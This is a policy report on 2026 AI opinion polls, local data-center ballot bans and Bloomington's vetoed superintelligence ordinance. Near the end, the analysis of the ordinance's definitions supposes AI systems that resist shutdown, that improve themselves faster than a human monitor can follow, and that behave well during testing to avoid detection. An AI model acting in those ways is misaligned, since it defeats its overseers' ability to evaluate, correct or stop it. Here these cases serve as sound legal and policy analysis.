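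### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to measure how much each part of a policy matters to people. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features were assigned at random. Because of the random assignment, if people chose proposals with a particular feature more often, that feature itself must have attracted them.

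In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. Every proposal was a plan to regulate AI, with three features that each had two versions:

- Its aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

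Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation (about 56 percent versus 44). This gap was roughly four times as large as that for either of the other features and about the same in all three areas.

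The 12 points understate the preference, because in some pairs both proposals had the same aim. Three features with two versions each give eight possible proposals. No pair contained two identical proposals, so each proposal could meet seven others, three of which shared its aim. In those 3/7 of pairs, neither aim could beat the other, and the average for each was 50 percent. If p is the share of people who chose safety when the two aims competed, then:

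0.56 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × p)

This gives a p of about 0.605, or roughly 60 percent for safety and 40 percent for innovation. The preference is clear but much weaker than the 73 to 23 split in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Some of the difference comes from including countries where people care less about safety than Americans do. The main analysis also included people who had failed an attention check, and careless answers pull any result toward 50–50. In the experiment, "innovation" was the aim of a regulation, which may sound safer than racing to stay ahead of the world.

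The countries' preferences were as follows:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
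| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

In China the result leaned toward safety, but with a p-value of 0.072 it could easily be due to chance. The two countries that lead in AI were the two where people didn't prefer international rules. This matters because AI company employees and Dario Amodei argue that a slowdown requires coordination between countries. Americans didn't oppose international rules in this experiment, though.

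Lundgren and Tallberg also provide some of the best evidence that worry leads to support for stricter policy. People who saw AI as a risk, considered its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did. This part of the study wasn't randomized, so a third factor, such as general caution, could make people both afraid of AI and keen on safety.

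Left–right ideology made no difference to what kind of rules people preferred, although Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favor government authority more. This doesn't conflict with the party gap in American polls, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on matters such as income equality and public ownership, and Democrats became clearly more worried about AI than Republicans only in 2026.

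Every proposal in the experiment allowed AI development to continue, so a preference for safety over innovation isn't evidence of support for a pause or a ban. Even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint when people rated each proposal separately. People in all seven countries seem to want AI regulated and care less about who regulates it.

### Does it change votes?

In a September Quinnipiac poll, about seven in ten people said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The hypothetical candidates differed only in their view of AI, while real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and the price of groceries, and usually belong to a party that the voter already likes or dislikes.

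AI ranked much lower when polls asked about it alongside other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll from 8 to 12 October in which 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy also led among registered voters, 84 percent of whom called it very important to their vote.

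The AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 voters in the 3 November midterms, found a similar gap between voters' opinions of AI and the priority they gave it. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about six in ten voters thought AI would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. Even if everyone in that quarter expected AI to do more harm, nearly six in ten of the voters who expected this didn't consider AI crucial. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half of all voters called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living.

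A quarter of the electorate could still decide many close races if AI changed how they voted. But some of them may want faster AI development, and people can call an issue crucial without it changing their vote.

Strictly speaking, salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, and these pollsters all mentioned AI to their respondents. An open question about the country's most important problem would almost certainly produce a lower figure than 35 percent, because most people name only one or two problems. In The Argument's late-spring poll, which came closer to an open question, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. AI may have become more salient over the summer, but the higher figures in October and November aren't evidence of this, because those pollsters let people choose more issues.

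Data centers seem to have entered more voters' thinking than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters. "Major" is a lower bar than the AP poll's "crucial", so this doesn't mean that data centers mattered twice as much as AI did in that poll. About half of AP's voters called the cost of living crucial, but about nine in ten called it either crucial or major. EconoTimes reports that when Gallup used a stricter label in October, 30 percent of registered voters rated data center construction "extremely important" to their vote.

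Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and CBS News concludes from this that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But Democrats were already more opposed, so the same pattern would appear even if the issue hadn't changed any votes. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their own area, and they still voted predominantly for Republicans. Some winning Democrats, such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had made data centers central to their campaigns, but Democrats generally did well that year because of inflation and Trump's unpopularity.

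For AI to change votes, people also have to think that one party would handle it better. In late September, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither, according to Labow. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, but his overall approval in polls that autumn was about the same, at 32 to 36 percent. Most voters who disapproved of his handling of AI seem to have disapproved of his overall performance too.

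## Keeping out the buildings: local bans on data centers

On 3 November 2026, local ballots in parts of 10 states included 41 questions about data centers. Voters favored limits in 40 cases, although it's far from obvious that most of these voters were voting about AI.

### How a site ban works in law

American towns and counties control most building through zoning, which divides land into areas for uses such as housing, farming and industry. A developer whose land is zoned for another use needs the council to rezone it, so a town can keep a data center out by refusing. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city rezoned four parcels of residential land for a proposed $6 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Residents petitioned for a vote on the changes, and about 80 percent of voters rejected each one, the radio station WOWO reports. Some rural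 areas have no zoning at all. Two measures in Adams County, Ohio, introduced zoning there, so a data center now needs land zoned for that use.

Many towns instead cap a data center's electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts, about what 20,000 average American homes use. According to the National Law Review, this limit roughly separates what people consider a normal data center from far larger "hyperscale" campuses. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis and demand is hard to measure. Limits can also be based on water use. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a ten-year Kansas ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons a day.

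News reports often describe power limits on data centers as outright bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) calls the measures in the Ohio cities of Piqua and Urbana outright bans, but *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (WYSO, 2026) reports limits of 25 megawatts in Piqua and 7.5 megawatts in Urbana.

Local governments typically use a moratorium to gain time to write rules. Denver passed one for a year and Minneapolis one for six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). A moratorium in Pulaski County, Arkansas, failed with eight of the ten votes it needed, after officials had mistakenly announced that it received all ten.

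A ban in a city charter is harder to undo than one in an ordinary local law, or ordinance. A council can usually repeal an ordinance by voting again. A charter works like a constitution, and in Ohio only the voters can amend it, so a later council can't drop the ban on its own. According to the lobbying firm MultiState, residents can use a ballot initiative to propose a new rule or a referendum to overturn one that lawmakers have passed.

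In Janesville, Wisconsin, any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site now needs approval from local voters. Ballotpedia News reports that the city council had been considering an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data center campus there. The requirement doesn't itself ban the campus, but the developer would need voter approval as well as a permit.

Officials and judges can keep a petition off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners were challenging, which left nothing to vote on. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

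Projects that already have approval are the hardest to stop. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has made enough progress under the old rules can finish the project under them. State law determines how much progress is enough, and Ohio courts haven't settled this for projects this large, according to Nick Owens, a lawyer quoted in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. Owens co-founded Conserve Ohio, which helps towns write such bans. About 80 percent of Trenton voters approved the cap while the company Prologis was already preparing its site. Owens argues that Prologis may have no vested right because it has done only site work. Prologis maintains that the vote doesn't affect its project.

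Restricting data centers can expose a city to expensive lawsuits. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana in June 2026 because zoning changes and a moratorium had blocked a data center for which the company had already submitted a site plan. The company offered to pay Urbana $50 million for permission to build. If the city continues to fight the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million in damages. Urbana's voters have since added the 7.5-megawatt cap, and its effect on the case is not yet known.

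### What voters decided in 2026

The phrase "40 out of 41" covers very different decisions. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists them one by one, and they add up as follows:

| Result on 3 November | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as caps on electrical demand | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
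| Voters refused a rezoning, a site or an agreement with a developer | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centers | 9 |
| Voters refused a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Only 20 of the 41 votes created a ban or a moratorium, and those were in five states (California, Florida, Kansas, Maine and Ohio). The New Republic's headline that all ten states voted for bans is therefore wrong. The margins were still large, averaging 49 percentage points according to Trish in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. She also notes that heavily Republican Edgewater, Florida, and heavily Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for bans.

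Published totals differ because some cover the whole year. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, adds six earlier votes to the 41. All six went against data centers, bringing the total to 46 losses for data centers in 47 votes. One of the six was in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, where 86 percent voted for a ban even though at least one project was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Redbud Consulting used its own rules for what counts as a data center measure in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and news outlets that relied on it reported 45 measures for 3 November alone.

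The industry's run of defeats ended on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. About 65 percent of voters approved two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, as Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports. Only about 1,006 people voted. The vote was about financing rather than permission to build, and construction had already started, so the result doesn't clearly show whether the town wanted a data center. Including the two Clarksville ordinances, voters had decided 49 measures in 2026 and favored limits in 46. Votes were still scheduled in Hollis, Maine, on 8 December and in Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December.

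These totals don't show how the average American town would vote. According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), 31 of the 38 measures known in September had reached the ballot through residents' petitions. Such petitions are unlikely in towns where nobody objects to data centers, so the votes come mostly from places where opposition was already organized.

### Upper Sandusky, Piqua, Ottawa and Harwood

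Upper Sandusky, a town of 6,600 people in northwestern Ohio, learned in June 2026 that Smartland Energy wanted to develop about 146 acres on its edge for data centers and a 150-megawatt gas power plant. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* describes how the campaign against the $900 million project began with a newspaper article that residents shared on Facebook. Smartland withdrew its zoning request, and in July the city council passed a six-month moratorium. Residents used that time to propose a charter amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts.

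The charter amendment nearly missed the ballot. Organizers believed they needed 155 signatures and handed in 301, but officials accepted only 192, and the charter turned out to require 212. With hours left, residents collected 50 more, of which 37 were valid. In November the amendment passed by 1,893 votes to 568, or about 77 percent.

In Piqua, the company J5 was due to build a $1 billion data center for Meta on 600 acres of city land. City commissioners had approved the project in an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026) reports that 67 percent voted for the cap and more than 70 percent voted to remove three commissioners from office. Neither vote clearly stops the project, and the city doesn't know whether the amendment applies to it. WHIO's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026)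 reports that residents will vote on another amendment to the same part of the charter on 2 February 2027.

*Can Kansas voters block data centers?* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) describes how Kansas residents used a state law that lets them petition for a local ordinance. In Ottawa, the city commission took no action on a petition for a ten-year ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, so two residents sued, and in October a judge ordered a vote. Almost 72 percent voted for the ban (O'Shea Becker, *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*). For ten years, only the voters can repeal or change it. The commission had ended its contract with the developer that wanted the site before the vote, so the ban mainly blocks future proposals.

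Harwood, a town of about 800 people near Fargo, was the only place where a limit failed. Its measure was much milder than a ban. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes it as a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* reports that about three-quarters of voters rejected the measure.

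Applied Digital started building in Harwood less than a month after residents heard of the plan in 2025. Councilman Chris Higgins feared that if the measure passed, the company would try to remove its land from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce also campaigned against the measure. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for it, thought the ballot description was so unfavorable that he would have voted no himself. A town that already has a data center can lose money by opposing it, whereas Upper Sandusky gave up only promised benefits.

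### Are these votes about AI?

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about the effects they expect on their bills and surroundings. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Isabel Nissley, who covered the campaigns, found that voters linked data centers to the cost of living because the buildings use so much electricity and energy costs are rising statewide. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water and officials who kept plans secret. Angela Huffman, an organizer in Upper Sandusky whose family has farmed nearby for six generations, worried about the area's rural character but told reporters that she doesn't oppose AI in general.

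Opponents of data centers give much the same reasons in national polls. In Quinnipiac's March poll, they mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* reports. Polling by Public First (2026) for a technology think tank also found that resources and costs were the top worry. The share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

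The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys allow a better test because they asked about both data centers and AI. Between the surveys that ended in March and July, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which could easily be chance. The Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* therefore describes views of AI as stable, and if they were, growing dislike of AI can't explain the rise in opposition to data centers.

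*Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 54 percent of people who never use AI expected harm from it, compared with 29 percent of heavy users, but the two groups opposed data centers about equally. This is good evidence that expecting harm from AI and opposing data centers have different sources, although age may hide a connection. Young adults use AI the most and were the age group most opposed to data centers, at 70 percent, so among people of the same age, those who dislike AI may still be more opposed.

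Some people join these campaigns because they fear AI. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that some activists object to the technology itself, which they think could replace workers, weaken critical thinking or even kill everyone. The second Annenberg survey ended before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so more voters may have had such fears in mind by November. People who are afraid of AI also have very few other ways to vote against it on a local ballot.

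Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners reported in Fortune (2026). The rest must have formed their view from news, friends or general distrust of the industry. This isn't evidence that they fear AI, since people can expect data centers to raise their electricity bills without living near one.

Anger at officials is easier to see in the results. Piqua's voters approved the cap and also removed three commissioners, and one resident said the project had felt sneaky. The caps fit a complaint about size better than a fear of AI. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, would accept a 25-megawatt data center in her town and others in nearby towns, but she objects to one city hosting everything.

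### Why polls on local data centers disagree

Polls in 2026 put opposition to a local data center anywhere from 41 to 75 percent. These are their results, in percent:

| Poll | When | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Gallup | Early March | 71 | 27 | 72 |
| Quinnipiac | March | 65 | – | – |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61 | 14 | 81 |
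| Politico/Public First | July | 41 | 24 | 63 |
| Heatmap | August | 75 | – | – |
| Quinnipiac | September | 72 | – | – |

Most of the gap between the two earliest polls comes from the difference in how many respondents took no side. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 30 percent were neutral. Gallup's figures, reported in Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), leave only 2 percent who took no side. Excluding these respondents reduces the gap from 22 points to 2.

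The polls' dates also matter, because opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys and 7 in Quinnipiac's. A poll from August should therefore show more opposition than one from March. Heatmap's 75 percent figure also comes from registered voters (2,045, according to TechRadar), while Annenberg surveyed adult citizens whether or not they were registered.

Politico's result is harder to explain because it shows the lowest opposition in the table, 41 percent, even though Politico asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. It remains the lowest when people who took no side are left out. We would expect more opposition to a site that close, and Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that voters' support falls as the site gets closer, from the country as a whole to their community to land near their home. Politico's sample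 may have been friendlier to technology than most. But Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that opposition in Politico's polling was up from 28 percent in January, when supporters outnumbered opponents. The pollsters disagree about the level of opposition, but all those that repeated their question in 2026 found a large increase.

### Do bans slow AI or move it?

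Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, gives a capacity of about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). A cap of 25 megawatts is about 2.6 percent of that:

25 / 946 ≈ 0.026

A company would need 38 data centers at the cap to match Colossus 2. It could answer users' questions from many small sites fairly easily, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is harder over long distances. A cap therefore keeps out the buildings that companies want for training the most capable models, while still allowing the smaller data centers that run much of the rest of the internet.

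The cap applies only inside the city or county that passed it. Upper Sandusky's covers land within the city limits, but some surrounding townships have no comparable zoning, and residents there have started organizing. Applied Digital first looked at Fargo, then switched to Harwood, just outside it, so local politics affected where the data center was built but not whether it was built.

A vote in Trenton has blocked an Amazon data center, at least for now. Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, reports that the new cap stops the city from annexing 600 acres for the project. Two days after the vote, the city council discussed Amazon's plans behind closed doors, according to WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026). Since the land lies outside the city, Amazon might still build there if it can get water, power and permission from someone else. It might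 also choose another state, and its customers are unlikely to notice a difference either way.

Nissley expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. A single ban also appears to have little effect on the industry. The Star reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The project that Upper Sandusky turned away was worth $900 million, or about 0.14 percent of that.

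Hundreds of bans could matter more than a single ban, because a company that leaves one town needs another with land, a strong grid connection and a willing council. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites Heatmap's count of more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centers. The United States has over 20,000 counties and municipalities, but most lack a grid connection strong enough for a hyperscale campus. The National Law Review reports early signs that finished data centers and fully approved sites are gaining value as new ones become harder to build. The resulting higher rents would slow AI companies slightly and benefit those who already own data centers.

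In individual cases so far, bans have delayed, blocked and moved projects, but these cases don't show that a local vote has caused any AI developer to train a model later or train a worse one.

### Jobs and taxes

The industry mainly argues that towns with bans are turning down money. In Ohio, a study for the Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned investment in data centers at $40 billion through 2030. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that communities without data centers could miss out on jobs and tax revenue. In Clarksville, state representative Aaron Pilkington promised more than 200 permanent, well-paid jobs and direct support for the city, the county and the hospital.

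Two hundred jobs is very few for a $6.6 billion project, about one for every $33 million, though it may be a lot in a small town. Most of the work ends when construction does. Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centers, since expensive equipment can bring in property tax for years without adding many children to the schools. How much a town receives depends on the deal. Clarksville's ordinances, for example, waive 65 percent of the property tax for 30 years.

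Debra Hobbs, who helped put those ordinances on the ballot, thought the city had offered far too much and should have renegotiated. She also suspected that the developer's spending in the town, including $150,000 for the school district, had won over voters. Pilkington said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbors and officials. Both explanations could be true. The city doesn't have to repay the bonds, so the tax waiver is its main direct cost. Even 35 percent of the tax on a huge new building may still be far more than the full tax on an empty field.

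In Pew's national survey in August, between 21 and 24 percent of respondents thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and tax revenue, and about as many thought they were mostly bad.

A local ban may not protect a town from higher electricity bills. Utilities spread many of their costs over a whole region, so a data center in the next township can raise the town's bills without paying it any tax. Higgins reasoned this way in Harwood, where he wanted the town to benefit if the project was going to happen anyway. Lawmakers can address electricity costs more directly. A bill in the Arkansas Senate would make data centers pay the full cost of supplying their power. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires developers to provide financial guarantees before they receive certain tax incentives.

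### State, national and foreign restrictions

A statewide moratorium prevents a developer from avoiding a local ban by moving to the next county. By 9 March 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to impose one, according to a count by Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers by August. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had previously supported expansion, ordered the pause in Texas. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship in November, called for an immediate moratorium until the state had more thorough rules.

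Campaigners in Ohio have proposed a state constitutional amendment that would forbid data centers above 25 megawatts. It missed the 2026 ballot because they couldn't collect 413,487 signatures by July. They now aim for November 2027 and have asked legislators for a 12-month moratorium in the meantime. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. A Massachusetts initiative would require two-thirds of local voters to approve each data center, but the earliest it could reach the ballot is 2028.

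Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium. The moratorium would force American developers to wait or build abroad.

Some foreign governments restricted data centers before ChatGPT existed. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and the Netherlands paused permits for hyperscale sites in early 2022. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new applications from data centers around Dublin, where they were straining the electricity supply. Since few people were worried about runaway AI at the time, these cases show that concerns about land and electricity can be enough to produce a ban.

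Singapore began allowing new data centers again in 2022, under strict conditions. During and after the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which was close enough to serve many of the same customers. Some of them would probably have built there anyway, because land and power were cheaper.

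## Keeping out a kind of AI: bans on superintelligence

Town officials can recognize a data center and refuse it a permit, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so a law against it has to describe it well enough for officials to recognize it. On 4 November 2026, the day after the votes on data centers, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed Ordinance 2026-29, which its supporters called the first law to ban superintelligence. All seven members present voted for it.

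The ordinance did not take effect because Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that she announced her decision on 19 November, shortly before her deadline. The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had received, and its first chance was a meeting on 2 December. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, said after the veto that he hoped to work out a version Thomson would sign.

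### What the council passed

Rollo first took up the subject in 2023, with a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that he withdrew it after an hour of debate, once Indiana University, whose main campus is in the city, had given its view. A similar resolution passed 9–0 on 10 June 2026, according to the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A resolution only states the council's opinion, while an ordinance can carry penalties.

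Rollo told the council that the ordinance covers a system that acts autonomously, outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive fields, and improves its own underlying technology without continuous human supervision.

RedState (2026) reprints the main clause from a post by Peter Jensen, whose Safe AI Forever Institute campaigned for the ban. The clause forbids any person or corporation to distribute superintelligence or deploy it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". It doesn't mention building superintelligence, so a company could arguably develop one in a Bloomington laboratory without violating the clause until it gave someone access.

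The city can fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day, or about $912,500 a year. It can also refer a case to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). But Rollo wrote in a memo to his colleagues that Section 2.90.040 "gives the city complete enforcement discretion", so the ban would create no financial liability.

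Reports conflict on how the ban could end. They agree that Rollo meant it to fill a gap until higher governments act, and RedState adds that it can expire if Indiana passes a qualifying law. RedState also describes a much harder route to repeal, in which scientists would have to agree that the technology is safe to 99.9999 percent certainty and more than 95 percent of registered voters would then have to approve. But Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the council removed the 95 percent requirement and possible fines for users before the final vote.

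Indiana Public Media is more likely to be right, because it interviewed Rollo after the vote and he confirmed that the city wouldn't go after users. Askins also reports amendments meant to protect ordinary users. In *Bloomington’s AI Ban Is a War on the Future*, the newsletter writer healthranger repeats the 95 percent requirement but claims that residents could pay $2,500 a day for visiting a website. This suggests that he was working from the October draft, and RedState may have made the same mistake. None of these reports settles whether the 99.9999 percent standard survived.

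The voter requirement and the safety standard would both have made repeal practically impossible. If 80 percent of registered voters turned out and all voted yes, the measure would still fail. The safety standard allows a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent is 50,000 times higher. Courts might not have enforced the voter requirement, since American courts generally don't let a council stop its successors from repealing an ordinary law.

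### The objections, and which ones the amendments met

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who specializes in cybersecurity, admires Rollo and agrees that AI needs regulation, but he called the ordinance pointless. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which would leave everyone asking how strong is too strong and how the city would know. Cate would rather Bloomington regulate things it controls, such as its road cameras and the software its police buy.

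Even with a perfect definition, the city could not examine the software on its own. A company could break the ordinance by letting someone in Bloomington use its app while keeping all its computers outside Indiana. A police officer who saw the app on a screen would learn almost nothing about the model behind it. The city would need the company's cooperation or a court order to find out whether the model met the definition.

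In the statement published by WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), Thomson added that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity. Bloomington had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. She also worried that the ban would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city. Rollo had tried to address this concern the night before, telling the council that local companies and the university don't use or build the kind of AI he wanted to ban. That would reassure investors only if they interpret the ban's definition as he does.

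Then there is preemption, a higher government's power to override a lower one's law. Rollo argues that Bloomington may set its own rules because neither Indiana nor Congress has passed a law on superintelligence. This might work until one of them does. Indiana's legislature has often overridden Bloomington before:

- *State Legislative Preemption in Indiana* (2018) cites a 2016 bill that halted the city's proposed ban on plastic bags.
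- Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* reports that state law keeps the city from setting a minimum wage.
- Legislators also added a last-minute section to the state budget that voided the city's plan to annex neighboring land.

A state law regulating superintelligence would supersede the ordinance. But legislators could also forbid cities to regulate AI and put nothing in the ban's place.

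The free-speech objection is hard to judge because its most prominent version misreads the ordinance. Healthranger argues that a city that can fine people for opening an AI website can fine them for any expression it dislikes, but the ordinance does not fine users, so most of that argument fails. A narrower version remains, because American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech in some cases, and an AI company could argue that the city is forbidding it to publish. The city could reply that it restricts what a system does rather than what it expresses. No court has ruled on the ordinance.

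The amendments dealt with the threat to ordinary users and probably with the problem that repeal would be nearly impossible. They made surveillance of residents less necessary, but the mayor's concern about it remained. They did little about testing, companies in other states or the city's authority. Thomson cited authority and enforcement when she vetoed the amended version.

Rollo concedes much of this. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that he called the ban currently unenforceable. He also doubts that OpenAI would notice a fine of $2,500 a day. He wants hundreds of cities to pass the same ban so that state and federal lawmakers have to take the subject seriously. He thinks local bans could also give residents grounds to seek an injunction, a court order that would make a company stop.

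His critics mostly attack the ordinance as a way to control AI in Bloomington. He defends it as a way to put pressure on other governments, which it could do even if it failed to control AI in the city.

### Where the line falls

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of the point at which an AI model becomes superintelligent, though he then offers his own, that it surpasses the smartest humans alive. The harder problem is that nobody has an agreed test that an inspector could run and defend in court.

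A frontier model from late 2026, running as an agent, meets the first of Bloomington's three conditions because agents already act autonomously. It fails the second if "virtually all cognitive fields" is read literally. The model beats nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it is hard to argue that it beats the best people at running a company for five years or raising a difficult teenager. It probably also fails the third, because people at the companies still decide what to train, even though AI now does much of the work of building new AI.

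People disagree even about whether superintelligence already exists. Indiana Public Media describes Cate as one of the experts who say "we're already there", while Rollo told the council that superintelligence "hasn't yet arrived".

Suppose a company builds a model that improves its own training. Every night it designs and runs experiments, keeps the changes that work and trains a slightly better version of itself. It is brilliant at this but mediocre at law, medicine and chemistry. Rollo's ordinance would allow this model because it isn't better than humans in virtually all fields. Yet Rollo fears this process more than anything else. He told Indiana Public Media that AI is doing a growing share of AI training, that the share will soon be close to 100 percent, and that "that's the threshold that we have to avoid". His ban would apply only after the process had produced the superintelligence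 he wants to prevent.

The supervision condition creates another gap. An AI that outperforms humans in virtually all fields would also outperform them at AI research, so it could improve its own technology if anyone let it. Whether the ban covers it could then depend on what "continuous human supervision" means. For example, a company might assign someone to monitor the system while it rewrites itself far faster than that person can read.

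By contrast, the Sanders–Casar bill's permanent ban covers only superhuman AI that can also resist shutdown. Its separate pause applies to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The table applies these rules to four systems, assuming that a system must meet every part of a definition.

| System | Bloomington's ban | Sanders–Casar permanent ban | Sanders–Casar pause |
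|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model of late 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Almost certainly covered |
| A narrow model that improves its own training | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on its size |
| A superhuman system under constant supervision that accepts shutdown | Arguably allowed | Allowed | Almost certainly covered |
| A superhuman system that improves itself unsupervised and can resist shutdown | Covered | Covered | Almost certainly covered |

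Both bans clearly apply only to the last system, and by then a fine or prison sentence may be of little use. It would also be hard to prove in advance that a system can resist shutdown, because a capable one might behave well during the test. The pause applies much earlier because it uses a count of arithmetic operations instead of a measure of intelligence.

### How a compute threshold works

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, using a common approximation:

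operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.
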